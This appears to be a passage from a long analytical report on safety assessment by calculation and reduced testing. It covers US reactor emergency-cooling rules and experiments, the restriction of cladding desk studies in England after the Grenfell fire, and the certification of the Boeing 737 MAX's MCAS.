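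- The hydrogen released may not exceed 1% of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can cool.
- Cooling must continue for as long as the fuel's radioactivity requires.

Appendix K to the same part of the Code governs the calculation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, counts about 40 required or acceptable features in it, many of them deliberately pessimistic. eCFR's *ECCS Evaluation Models* normally requires the engineer to assume that the reactor has been running at 102% of its licensed power and that fission products give off 20% more heat than a 1971 draft standard specifies. In a 3,000-megawatt reactor, when this heat is 3% of power, the true figure would be about 90 megawatts, but the calculation must use 110. The engineer must also assume the most damaging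 single failure of emergency equipment.

Another assumption looks like a direct response to Semiscale. When a pipe breaks on the inlet side of a pressurised-water reactor, steam may sweep emergency water past the core and out of the break. The engineer has to subtract all the water injected while this is happening, even if the computer code shows some of it reaching the core. The engineer therefore doesn't need to predict exactly how much water gets through, as long as the code correctly identifies when the sweeping stops.

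This approach builds in a safety margin without measuring it. Regulators need to know only that each assumption errs on the safe side, which is much easier to establish than the true value. However, an assumption that makes one part of an accident worse may make another part milder, so Appendix K requires engineers to try alternatives for some assumptions and use the one that gives the worst result. For example, they must calculate with several rates of outflow through the break and extend the range if the highest temperature would occur outside it.

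The chosen numbers can also be hard to justify later. When the NRC considered relaxing the 2% allowance on power, it could find no explicit basis for the figure in the 1974 record, according to a passage quoted in *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry. The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) let plants use a smaller allowance, which the current text of the rule requires them to justify by the accuracy of their instruments. This seems reasonable if the original allowance was meant only for instrument error, but if it also covered something else, nobody can now tell what the smaller one leaves out.

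### LOFT, a small reactor built for the accident

The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho, or LOFT, came closest to the experiment Weinberg wanted. It was a working 50-megawatt reactor with roughly a sixtieth of the volume of a large commercial plant and a core about half as tall. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, had redirected the project towards checking the codes. Changing specifications and strict quality rules then delayed it for years, and its first nuclear pipe-break test was not until December 1978. By then the United States had licensed dozens of power reactors based on the calculations.

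In the first two large-break tests, L2-2 and L2-3, the fuel stayed cooler than predicted. In *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, Leach and Linebarger attribute this to water rewetting the cladding throughout the core. The pretest calculation for L2-3 overestimated maximum temperatures by about 100°C in most of the core. According to *Posttest Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiment L2-3*, the rewetting occurred early in the blowdown, and the predictions did not include it.

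The error was on the safe side, and the industry could fairly cite it as support for its plants. But the codes had failed to predict rewetting during blowdown, a dominant event in the accident they were written to model. Codes can also miss harmful events, as Semiscale had shown. Appendix K forbids engineers to count on such rewetting during blowdown, even when their own calculation supports it.

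If the pumps keep running in the first seconds of an accident, they push water through the core. To prevent this in test L2-5, in June 1982, the operators switched the pumps off within one second. They also delayed the emergency injection. The cladding reached about 805°C, some 400°C below the limit, before water covered the core again. The team detected no core damage. Groups in several countries then tried to reproduce the test with their computer codes. They calculated the heating of the cladding adequately but were less successful in calculating when water cooled it.

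### Realistic calculation and the 59 runs

By the 1980s, experiments had convinced the regulator that its required calculations were too pessimistic. In one early comparison, a best-judgement calculation gave a peak temperature 980°F lower than the Appendix K method for the same local power. The NRC amended the rule in 1988, describing the old methods as "highly conservative". Plants could keep using Appendix K or switch to a realistic calculation. Those that switched had to compare their computer code with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in the result, and show a "high level of probability" of staying within the limits. In practice, this came to mean a probability of 95%.

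Dozens of inputs are uncertain, including the initial power, the heat from radioactive decay and the resistance of the pipes. Trying every combination would take far too many runs, so engineers adopted a method based on work by the statistician Samuel Wilks in the 1940s. They give each input a range and a probability distribution, draw a random value for each one, run the code, and repeat with new values.

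The number of runs comes from the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound on clean trials. If more than 5% of all possible outcomes exceeded the temperature limit, 59 independent runs would all stay below it less than 5% of the time. So if all 59 stay below the limit, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes do too. The number of runs needed does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain. An engineer who wants to allow one run above the limit has to plan for 93 runs from the start.

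The planning matters because repeated attempts invalidate the guarantee. If slightly more than 5% of outcomes exceed the limit, a set of 59 runs passes about 5% of the time. An engineer who tried ten fresh sets would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one that passes, and could report that set as if it were the only one run.

The 95% figure applies only after the pipe has broken, so it is stricter than it may seem next to aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours. If such a break happened once in 100,000 years of operation, a 5% chance of exceeding the limit would mean exceeding it once in two million years, and that would not necessarily cause a meltdown.

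The more serious weakness is that the 59 runs all come from the same code. If the code leaves out a physical process, every run leaves it out, and more runs only estimate the wrong result more precisely. The input ranges matter as much, because if an engineer sets them too narrowly, the runs will cluster below the limit whatever the real plant would do. Evidence that the code is right therefore has to come from experiments such as LOFT, not from the statistics. Developers who test self-driving cars in simulators have the same problem.

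When errors are found later, the regulation requires the plant to report, at least once a year, every correction that affects the calculated temperature. It must report within 30 days if the changes add up to more than 50°F. Changes are added regardless of direction, so a 30°F increase and a 30°F decrease count as 60°F. This is much stricter than the FAA's practice of leaving evacuation analyses in manufacturers' files.

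### Disputes over the limits

Even a perfect code could give misleading results if the cladding limits were wrong. In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), the NRC proposed replacing those limits because research had found new ways the metal becomes brittle during an accident. In *Draft Final Rule* (2016), Victor McCree, the NRC's senior staff official, asked the commissioners to approve a final version. The eCFR text published in July 2026 still had the old limits and listed no amendment after 2007.

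Mark Leyse petitioned the NRC to change the rules, citing experiments that severely damaged whole assemblies of fuel rods. The NRC refused in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*. In 2022, Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to drop the temperature and oxidation limits.

More tests of real fuel would help settle such disputes, but the United States had long been unable to run them under accident conditions. *US restores loss of coolant safety testing capability* describes how Idaho National Laboratory regained that ability with a capsule that holds a fuel sample in water. The capsule drains the water rapidly and exposes the sample to a burst of reactor power. Because these tests cover only fuel, they can improve the limits but cannot show how water moves through a whole plant.

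### Designing a rig whose results carry over

A model that shrinks every dimension of a reactor equally will not behave like the reactor, because the effects of gravity, friction and heat loss change with size in different ways. Engineers begin with the processes that determine whether the core stays covered with water. They write equations for each process and reduce them to ratios without units, such as the force driving the flow divided by the friction resisting it. If the important ratios are the same in the test rig and the reactor, events should unfold in the same way, though perhaps faster.

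The AP600, a reactor that Westinghouse designed in the 1980s and 1990s, needs no pumps for emergency cooling because water flows down into the core from tanks above it. Oregon State University built a rig called APEX to test this system at a quarter of the real height. The speed of falling water is proportional to the square root of the height it falls, so water moves half as fast in the rig as in the reactor.

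| Quantity | APEX relative to AP600 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1/4 | chosen by the designers |
| Flow speed | 1/2 | square root of 1/4 |
| Duration of events | 1/2 | a quarter of the distance at half the speed |
| Cross-section | 1/48 | chosen by the designers |
| Volume | 1/192 | 1/4 × 1/48 |
| Flow rate and heating power | 1/96 | 1/48 × 1/2 |

The AP600's core produces about 1,940 megawatts, so decay heat at 3% of power is 58 megawatts, but the rig needs only 0.6 megawatts. A process that takes an hour in the reactor takes half an hour in the rig. Each litre of water in the rig receives twice the power for half the time, so it warms by the same amount as in the reactor.

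No scaled rig can match the reactor in every respect. A pipe with 1/48 of the cross-section has about seven times as much wall for each litre of water, so the metal stores and loses relatively more heat. APEX also could not run at the reactor's full pressure, so Westinghouse used a second rig in Italy, which had full height and full pressure but was extremely narrow. A code that correctly predicts results in rigs with different distortions is less likely to be right by accident.

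Full-size tests of single parts can reveal effects that narrow rigs miss. In the 1980s, engineers in Mannheim, Germany, examined the Semiscale problem in a full-size reactor vessel, using injected steam to imitate the core. They found that the effect seen in Semiscale was real but exaggerated. Steam still carried some emergency water out of the break, but much of the rest ran down the far side of the vessel, a path that barely exists in a narrow rig.

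The NRC certified the AP600 in 1999 without a prototype. No utility built an AP600, but Westinghouse reused much of the test evidence for the larger AP1000. This reuse was partly a reduced assessment with the AP600 as the reference product, and it required a new scaling analysis to show that the AP600 test rigs also represented the larger plant.

### When a new design needs a prototype

Section 50.43(e) of Title 10 now sets out the evidence needed for reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997, or that rely on passive or other innovative safety features. Under eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*, the applicant may demonstrate each safety feature by analysis, tests, experience or a combination of them. The applicant must also show that the features work acceptably together, and that there are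 enough data to check the analytical tools across normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents.

The alternative is to test a prototype over the same range of conditions. The eCFR defines a prototype as a plant similar to the standard design in all features and size, though it may have extra safety equipment. The NRC can also restrict where it is located and how it operates. A prototype is therefore necessary only when an applicant cannot assemble enough evidence in other ways. NRC's *Testing Needs and Prototype Plants* describes guidance that the agency's staff drafted in 2017 on identifying such cases.

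Some supporters of nuclear power think the rules make prototypes too unattractive. Atomic Insights' *Can prototype nuclear reactors be licensed in the US under current rules?*, from a blog that favours the industry, argues that models are of limited use without real data, and that partial test loops cost a great deal without developing the suppliers that a full plant will need. This is close to Weinberg's position on the value of a full-scale test, although a prototype would not settle his main concern, since nobody would cut its largest pipe to test the emergency cooling either.

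Recent changes give developers more freedom in choosing their evidence. Part 53, a new licensing route that eCFR (2026) dates to 30 March 2026, requires developers to demonstrate that each design feature meets its criteria. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, they can do this through analysis, test programmes, prototype testing, operating experience or a combination, whereas section 50.43(e) makes prototype testing a separate route.

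Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directs the NRC to create a faster approval route for reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has already tested, and to concentrate on risks that those departments have not addressed. Operating a real reactor gives better evidence than a small rig about how a design behaves in normal use and mild disturbances. It may add little evidence about a large pipe break, and a test reactor is often smaller than the version its developer wants to sell. The order also makes the NRC depend on safety judgements by departments that want the reactors built, a conflict of interest that Congress tried to end when it broke up the AEC.

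## Cladding on tall buildings: desk studies and their restriction after Grenfell

Testing the outer wall of a tower block at full scale is much easier than testing a reactor's emergency cooling, which could ruin the reactor. A laboratory can build a section of the wall and light a fire at the bottom. In England in 2018, such a test cost about £48,000, and an expert's written opinion that an untested wall would pass cost about £6,450, according to *Amendments to statutory guidance on assessments in lieu of test* (2018) by MHCLG, then the housing ministry. The ministry was proposing to restrict these opinions after the Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people in June 2017.

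The written opinion is officially called an assessment in lieu of test, though the construction industry usually calls it a desk study or desktop study. It is a reduced assessment whose reference products are walls that laboratories have already tested.

### How a wall gained approval

The Building Regulations require the external walls of every building to resist the spread of fire adequately. Approved Document B, the government's guidance on fire safety, describes ways to comply. Building control inspectors, who work for the council or a private firm, check the design.

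MHCLG's *Assessments of External Wall Cladding Systems* (2018), a circular to building control, describes two options in the guidance for buildings with a storey 18 metres or more above the ground. The builder could use only insulation and filler of limited combustibility, which barely burn, or show that the complete wall met the criteria in the report BR 135, using data from a large fire test, BS 8414. The outer surface also needed a good rating in small-scale tests, such as the British Class 0.

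The tests for Class 0 measure how far flame spreads across a small sample and how much heat the sample adds to a furnace. They suit quick comparisons between products but reveal little about how a wall made of several layers burns. For example, an aluminium composite panel has a sheet of plastic between two thin sheets of aluminium, and in a small test the metal can keep the flame away from the plastic.

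For a BS 8414 test, the laboratory builds a section of wall at least eight metres tall, with panels, insulation, air gap and fixings. A stack of burning timber in a chamber at the base imitates a fire breaking out of a window. Temperature sensors sit 2.5 metres and five metres above the chamber. The wall fails if the temperature at an upper sensor, on the surface or between the layers, rises by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within 15 minutes of the fire reaching the lower sensors. The materials are full size, but the sample has no windows and covers only a few storeys, so this is a large restricted test, although MHCLG calls it full-scale.

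In practice, builders had two more options. A fire engineer could analyse the whole building, including its alarms and escape routes, or an expert could write a desk study, listing how the new wall differed from walls that had passed and arguing that the differences would not make it fail. This is reasonable for a small change, such as a new paint colour. However, critics complained that some cladding studies relied on too little test data, and Dame Judith Hackitt, who reviewed the building rules for the government after the fire, questioned whether some of the people writing them were competent.

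Part of the problem was that whoever paid for a test owned the data. The cheapest evidence, at about £2,100, was a report on an identical wall that had already passed, but the report's owner could refuse to release it. Consultants working for MHCLG listed a shortage of comparable successful tests as one reason desk studies could be inadequate.

### The evidence for Grenfell's panels

A public inquiry chaired by Sir Martin Moore-Bick found that the fire at Grenfell Tower spread so fast mainly because of the tower's aluminium composite panels, whose polyethylene cores acted as fuel. According to *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), the manufacturer, Arconic, sold the panels as Reynobond 55 PE. In April 2014 it sent the cladding contractor a certificate specifically to support their use on the tower, and the contractor passed it to the main builder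 and the architects. The British Board of Agrément had issued the certificate. It was one of several commercial bodies whose certificates manufacturers used to reassure customers.

By July 2006, Arconic's senior staff knew that the company had no valid British fire certification for Reynobond 55 PE with the type of coating later used on Grenfell Tower. The company had a Class 0 result from 1997 for an earlier panel, Reynobond 160 PE, and good results from 2006 for another panel, Reynobond 33 PE. Claude Wehrle of Arconic argued in a written statement that 55 PE should do as well as 33 PE because it had thicker aluminium and proportionally less plastic.

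This is the reasoning used in a desk study, and it has some merit, but Moore-Bick and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone at Arconic had analysed the 33 PE results to see whether they carried over. The 1997 panel had a different core and coating, and the laboratory had stated that its results covered only the specimens tested. In 2006, Arconic's UK sales representative had warned colleagues that the company was giving customers certificates that did not apply to the products they were buying.

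Arconic also had test results for 55 PE itself. In December 2004 a French laboratory had tested it under the European rules, both as flat panels riveted to a frame and as cassettes, which are panels folded into shallow trays and hung on hidden rails. The riveted panels earned class B, a good rating, but the cassettes, the form used on Grenfell Tower, did far worse. The Inquiry found that Arconic had concealed the cassette result from the British Board of Agrément, whose certificate then gave class B without distinguishing the two forms. Wehrle was therefore defending 55 PE by its resemblance to other panels even though it had done badly in its own cassette test.

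The European test also lets a laboratory leave out extreme results. The laboratory normally burns three specimens and averages their scores. If the average misses the limit for the class, the laboratory may burn two more, drop the highest and lowest of the five scores, and average the other three. Suppose the limit is 120, lower scores are better, and the first three specimens score 100, 110 and 180. Their average is 130, so the product fails. If the next two score 105 and 115, the laboratory drops the 100 and the 180, and the product passes with an average of 110. The rule keeps one unusual specimen from failing a good product, but a buyer who sees only the class will not learn that one of the five specimens burned badly.

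According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, building control should have caught any errors in the choice of materials before work on the tower began, but failed to.

### Large tests that misled buyers

Most of the insulation behind the panels was RS5000, a plastic foam made by Celotex. Foam of this kind could not meet the standard for limited combustibility, so manufacturers who wanted to sell it for tall buildings needed it to pass a BS 8414 test. The trade magazine Inside Housing reports that Celotex rebranded an existing product, FR5000, as RS5000 to enter that market. According to Building, another trade magazine, FR5000 had failed a test in 2014.

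In May 2014 a wall containing the foam passed the test. According to Inside Housing, Barbara Lane, a fire expert working for the Inquiry, later revealed that the wall also contained 6 mm boards of fire-resisting magnesium oxide between the temperature sensors. The promotional material did not mention the boards. Celotex has acknowledged that the wall differed from its description in the test report, and says its current management did not know this until a review after the fire. The Inquiry concluded that Celotex had set out to mislead its customers, and that the laboratory, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), was complicit.

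Even a pass obtained honestly would not have covered Grenfell Tower, because the tested wall had cement-based panels that do not burn. Celotex's promotional material stated that the result applied only to the system tested. A designer who read this carefully would have known that the combination of foam and polyethylene panels still needed separate evidence.

Another manufacturer, Kingspan, had been misusing a test result for longer. A wall containing its K15 foam passed a BS 8414 test in 2005, and Kingspan then marketed K15 as suitable for tall buildings in general. It continued to do so after changing the foam's composition in 2006, and after walls with the new version did very badly in tests in 2007 and 2008. Grenfell Tower had only a small amount of K15, but Moore-Bick and colleagues examined the product closely because they found that Kingspan's testing and marketing had encouraged unethical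 practices in the supply of insulation for high-rise buildings.

These cases weaken the argument that regulators should always prefer a large-scale test to a desk study. A test is evidence about the wall that was tested, so a report that describes a different wall is misleading. Anyone who based a desk study on the Celotex report would have been extrapolating from a wall that nobody had tested.

In February 2026 the government proposed a national regulator for construction products with the power to demand test information, according to the law firm Thomson Snell & Passmore's update *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026). That power could expose withheld failures such as Arconic's cassette test, but it would help less with hidden boards, which were missing from the test report itself. To detect those, someone independent would have to inspect the wall before the laboratory lit the fire.

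### Seven walls in the summer of 2017

After the fire, the government commissioned BS 8414 tests of seven walls. All had aluminium composite panels with a core of plain polyethylene (as at Grenfell Tower), fire-retardant polyethylene, or a mostly mineral material of limited combustibility. The insulation was either stone wool, which does not burn, or a plastic foam. The foam was polyisocyanurate (PIR), the type Celotex sold for Grenfell Tower, or phenolic, the type used in K15.

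| Core of the panel | PIR foam | Phenolic foam | Stone wool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene | fail | not in the series | fail |
| Fire-retardant | fail | fail | pass |
| Limited combustibility | pass | not in the series | pass |

The results show how a desk study can go wrong when it overlooks that the safety of a panel or a foam depends on what surrounds it. Suppose an assessor knew only about the two passing tests in which just one component could burn. The fire-retardant panel had passed with stone wool, and PIR foam had passed behind the mineral-cored panel. The assessor might have concluded that the fire-retardant panel and PIR foam would pass together, but that wall failed.

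Inference was more reliable from a more combustible wall to a less combustible one. In this series, replacing one component with a less combustible one never turned a pass into a fail. An assessor who knew that the mineral-cored panel had passed with PIR foam could safely have predicted that it would also pass with stone wool. These results give some support to desk studies limited to such improvements, although the series tested only a few combinations and burned each wall once.

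The series also varied only the panels and the insulation. In draft guidance published the following year, MHCLG warned that small differences in fixings, joints, dimensions and air gaps can significantly affect how a product performs. Arconic's cassettes are a clear example. A desk study that compares lists of materials can miss all of these differences.

### The consultation of 2018

In her interim report of December 2017, Hackitt recommended that the government "significantly restrict the use of desktop studies". She wanted them used only where appropriate, by competent people with enough relevant test evidence. MHCLG consulted on new guidance in April and May 2018. Under its draft, anyone writing a desktop study would follow the official standard for extending the results of the relevant test or, if there was none, the principles of BS EN 15725, a general European standard. They would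 also have to identify the test evidence they had used, so that others could check it.

MHCLG also asked whether it should go further and ban desk studies, either for all products or only for walls tested to BS 8414. It received 235 responses, though many people skipped questions. MHCLG's *Government Response to the Consultation on Amendments to Statutory Guidance on Assessments* (2018) gives these counts:

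| Question | Yes | No | Don't know or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict desk studies, as Hackitt recommended? | 159 | 24 | 5 |
| Agree with the draft on how to carry them out? | 53 | 72 | 12 |
| Agree with the draft on who may do so? | 91 | 81 | 10 |
| Agree with the draft on when they are allowed? | 98 | 65 | 18 |
| Ban them for all construction products? | 50 | 126 | 11 |
| Ban them for walls tested to BS 8414? | 59 | 88 | 36 |

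Almost everyone wanted restrictions, but more people rejected than accepted the draft rules on how to carry out a study. Most of those who rejected them wanted an outright ban. Councils generally supported restrictions but disliked both these rules and the ones on who could carry out a study. They wanted clear definitions of words such as "competence" and were split over a total ban. The Local Government Association, which speaks for councils nationally, publicly supported one. Surveyors, designers and engineers were divided too. One argued that even qualified people should not write desk studies because the method was too open to abuse.

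Most manufacturers opposed a ban on desk studies. They had a commercial interest in the cheaper method, but also a practical argument. Furnaces for fire-resistance tests take samples of at most about three metres by three, so nobody can test a larger door or glass screen whole. The UK Government's *Final Impact Assessment* gives yearly estimates for eight product groups other than cladding, totalling about 1,500 tests and 7,200 desk studies. If tests had to replace all the desk studies, laboratories would need to run nearly six times as many tests.

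This argument is weaker for cladding, because a laboratory can build a section of almost any wall. Opponents of a ban replied that testing every combination of material and fixing would be impractical or very expensive. Some supporters thought that walls were too complex to assess reliably on paper and that there were too few tests to reason from. The 2017 results favour the supporters, except where a change is trivial or clearly an improvement.

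### From a circular to a ban

On 10 September 2018, before the government had decided, MHCLG told building control to accept new applications for tall buildings only if they followed one of the two options in the existing guidance. Inspectors were to reject proposals without clear evidence that the materials were of limited combustibility or that a relevant BS 8414 test had been successful, so for the time being a desk study was no longer enough.

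The government then went further than Hackitt had recommended. From 21 December 2018 it banned combustible materials in the external walls of new buildings with a storey more than 18 metres above the ground if they contained flats, or were hospitals, care homes, student housing or boarding-school dormitories. The ban did not cover offices, and ministers added hotels only in 2022.

The ban removed most of the need for desk studies on the buildings it covers, because it also ended the use of BS 8414 tests to justify a combustible wall. Inspectors now check each material against a fixed class, which small-scale tests can establish, instead of having to predict how a panel and a foam will burn together. Like the pessimistic assumptions in reactor calculations, this approach avoids a difficult prediction by leaving a wide safety margin.

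A drawback of the ban is that it excludes some walls that would pass the test. Three of the seven walls tested in 2017 passed, but only the one with the mineral-cored panel and stone wool would satisfy the new rule. The ban also prevents the use of laminated glass in balcony railings on tall blocks, although in 2026 the government proposed exempting certain types after extensive laboratory and large-scale experiments.

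In the summer of 2018 the government also advised against using desk studies to justify the performance of fire doors made of glass-reinforced plastic, because the standards clearly required tests. The industry withdrew the doors it could not show met the standard and promised to bring them back only with full test evidence.

### The conditions for a desk study

Desk studies remain possible for other products, and for cladding on buildings outside the ban. MHCLG set these conditions in December 2018:

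- Nobody may use an assessment for cladding or other external wall materials covered by the ban.
- For other products, an assessment is acceptable only where a test is clearly impractical or not feasible. If a product is too large for the furnace, the manufacturer must first test it at a smaller scale.
- There must be enough relevant test evidence to support the conclusion.
- The organisation that carries out the assessment must have the necessary expertise, for example as an officially recognised testing body or a laboratory accredited for the test in question.
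- The author must follow the standard for extending that test's results or, if none exists, the principles of BS EN 15725.
- The report must identify the test evidence.
- If the assessment extends BS 8414 results, it must follow a new British standard, which became BS 9414.

The current text of Approved Document B, quoted in the Building Safety Regulator's *Review of Approved Document B* (2026), states that assessments are not "a way to avoid a test where one is necessary" and that tests with different classification criteria are unlikely to provide relevant evidence. A Class 0 result should therefore not support a claim about performance in a BS 8414 test.

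The requirement to identify the evidence may be the most useful of these conditions, because it lets inspectors find gaps in the reasoning. They still cannot find a test that the manufacturer has not disclosed, or a board that the test report leaves out. The conditions also require that testing be impractical, but a manufacturer and an inspector may disagree about how much expense makes it so.

### Did the new rules legitimise desk studies?

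Some critics thought the 2018 proposal would legitimise desk studies instead of restricting them. The old guidance gave two options for tall walls, and neither mentioned desk studies, as the September circular confirmed. But the draft named assessment as one of three ways to demonstrate the fire performance of any product, including cladding.

MHCLG's own forecast supported the critics. Its consultants expected the draft to lead to about a third more desk studies for residential and hotel cladding over ten years than if the rules stayed the same, because clearer rules would make the industry more confident in desk studies. They also expected about a third fewer builders to use reports on identical walls that had already passed, even though they estimated that such a report would cost only about a third as much as a desk study under the new rules. The draft was meant to restrict desk studies,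 but on this forecast it would have replaced some direct evidence with extrapolation.

The ministry replied that desk studies were already an established part of the system. An appendix to Approved Document B allowed them in principle, but with few conditions. If the government did nothing, the industry might return to careless studies once memories of the fire faded. Better rules could improve safety even if the number of studies rose.

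The critics were largely right about the draft, but their objection applies less to the final rules, which limit desk studies to cases where testing is impractical. The draft had no such limit. The ban also excluded most of the tall residential buildings on which the forecast was based. For products other than cladding, the UK Government expected the final rules to increase the number of tests. It estimated the total extra cost of the new rules at about £25 million over ten years.

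### BS 9414 and the review of 2026

BS 9414 sets rules for applying BS 8414 results to walls that differ from the ones tested. In 2024 the Inquiry urged caution about BS 9414 and recommended that the government state clearly that the standard is no substitute for an assessment by a suitably qualified fire engineer. Hackitt had worried about expert opinion with too few rules, while the Inquiry worried that people would follow rules without enough expert judgement. The two concerns are compatible, because a standard can limit which conclusions an engineer may draw but cannot anticipate every difference between walls.

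Expert judgement also remains central for existing buildings, which the ban on new combustible walls does not cover. *Building Safety* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, describes a bill that would require owners of many residential blocks at least 11 metres or five storeys high to assess the fire risk of their external walls. If a general fire risk assessment raised concerns, a specialist would probably use PAS 9980, a method for judging how fire could spread over or within the walls. This makes sense for an occupied building, since the specialist can examine the wall as built. The result is still an opinion about how the wall would burn, and its quality depends on how much of the wall the specialist opens up.

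The Building Safety Regulator, which now oversees the guidance, published research on it in December 2025 and opened a consultation on 25 March 2026. It proposed extending the guidance on external walls to the whole wall system and to buildings of any height. However, it preferred to keep the wording on BS 9414 general, because other methods of extending test results may exist. It asked only whether the existing text was clear enough about the need for sufficient test data.

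This addresses only part of the Inquiry's recommendation. General wording avoids promoting BS 9414 above other methods, but it does not include a warning to designers that the standard cannot replace an engineer's assessment. The consultation closed on 1 July 2026, and the Building Safety Regulator still listed no outcome in August. The target date for any changes is 2 September 2029, more than 12 years after the fire.

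## The Boeing 737 MAX: a changed aircraft assessed on assumptions

The Boeing 737 MAX had a dangerous combination of parts, as did some of the cladding tested in 2017, when a fire-retardant panel passed with stone wool behind it and failed with foam. Boeing added a new control function to an existing airliner and connected it to a sensor carried over from the previous model. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from that sensor triggered the new function, and two aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

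### How the FAA assesses a changed aircraft

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. The MAX, approved in March 2017, was the twelfth model derived from it, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. For a derived model, the FAA amends the existing certificate instead of starting again. Under the Changed Product Rule, the manufacturer must show that the changed parts, and any parts the changes affect, meet the safety standards. The rest keeps its earlier approval. This is a reduced assessment that uses the older aircraft as the reference product. The FAA allows a similar assessment for evacuation when a cabin layout changes.

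Changed parts of an aircraft normally have to meet current standards, but a manufacturer may use older standards if meeting the current ones would be impractical or add little to safety. Boeing obtained this exception for the MAX's cockpit alerts. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and too expensive.

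After the second crash, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. The rule worked for separate changes, but it did not require analysis of how all the parts interacted. This gap mattered for the sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Their readings controlled the new function, but the rule gave no reason to reassess them because Boeing had not changed them and the new function did not affect them.

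### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and at high angles of attack they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, explains how MCAS worked.

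MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand, the wing flaps were retracted, and one sensor reported an angle of attack above a threshold. It then moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

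On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered these movements but only partly reversed the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The flight data suggest that the crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, as the emergency procedure requires, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down. The power was apparently back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

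### Four seconds to respond

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Engineers grade each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the grade determines how strict the safety requirements are. Boeing graded a false activation in normal flight as major, meaning it might reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload. Boeing based this grade on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly.

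That assumption was an analytic proxy for the behaviour of real crews. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before they respond to a simulated fault, often allowing one second for recognition and three for reaction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat these figures as a prediction of what airline pilots would do. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who responded in four seconds would face

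0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

of movement, which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome. In the two accidents, the first automatic movements lasted ten and nine seconds. At the same rate, that is 2.7 and 2.4 degrees.

The Review found no study that supported the four seconds. The three-second part dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In several FAA studies, pilots of private and other non-airline aircraft took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a fault. In a NASA study, airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify the recognition time they assumed only if it was less than one second.

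The safety argument depended on pilots responding to a false activation in four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to one in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, though it accepted that Boeing had no duty to do so. One slow response is weak evidence about the average pilot, but it was reason enough to doubt the argument, especially because a test pilot in a simulator has more warning than an airline crew.

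A second calculation also made the requirements easier to meet. Boeing graded an MCAS failure in some flight conditions as hazardous, so its probability could be no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by the probability of flying in those conditions, which it put at one in a thousand. This allowed the system itself to have a failure probability as high as one in ten thousand. The Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant to help engineers choose flight tests, not to support this calculation. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the two events as independent, although a failure that forces the nose down can itself take an aircraft into unusual conditions.

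### Simulator trials without the alerts

Boeing used an engineering simulator to test how pilots responded to a false activation of MCAS. The engineers moved the stabiliser at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the control column and saw the nose drop.

This restricted test left out most of what the accident crews experienced. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor also disturbs the airspeed and altitude readings. On both accident flights, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started around take-off. The crews also received alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the captain's and first officer's sides differed. The NTSB found that neither the simulator trials nor the written safety assessment had examined how these signals together would affect the pilots' response.

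Boeing explained that it wanted to test the response to the movement, whatever its cause. Isolating one effect is often good experimental practice, but here the likely cause also produced distractions. The trial left these out, so an aircraft could pass even if its alerts would confuse the crew.

When the Review team tried Boeing's engineering simulator in 2019, the simulator also did not reproduce how hard the trim wheel can be to turn by hand. The crew have to turn it by hand once they cut the power to the stabiliser motor, and it becomes harder to turn the faster the aircraft flies and the further the stabiliser has moved.

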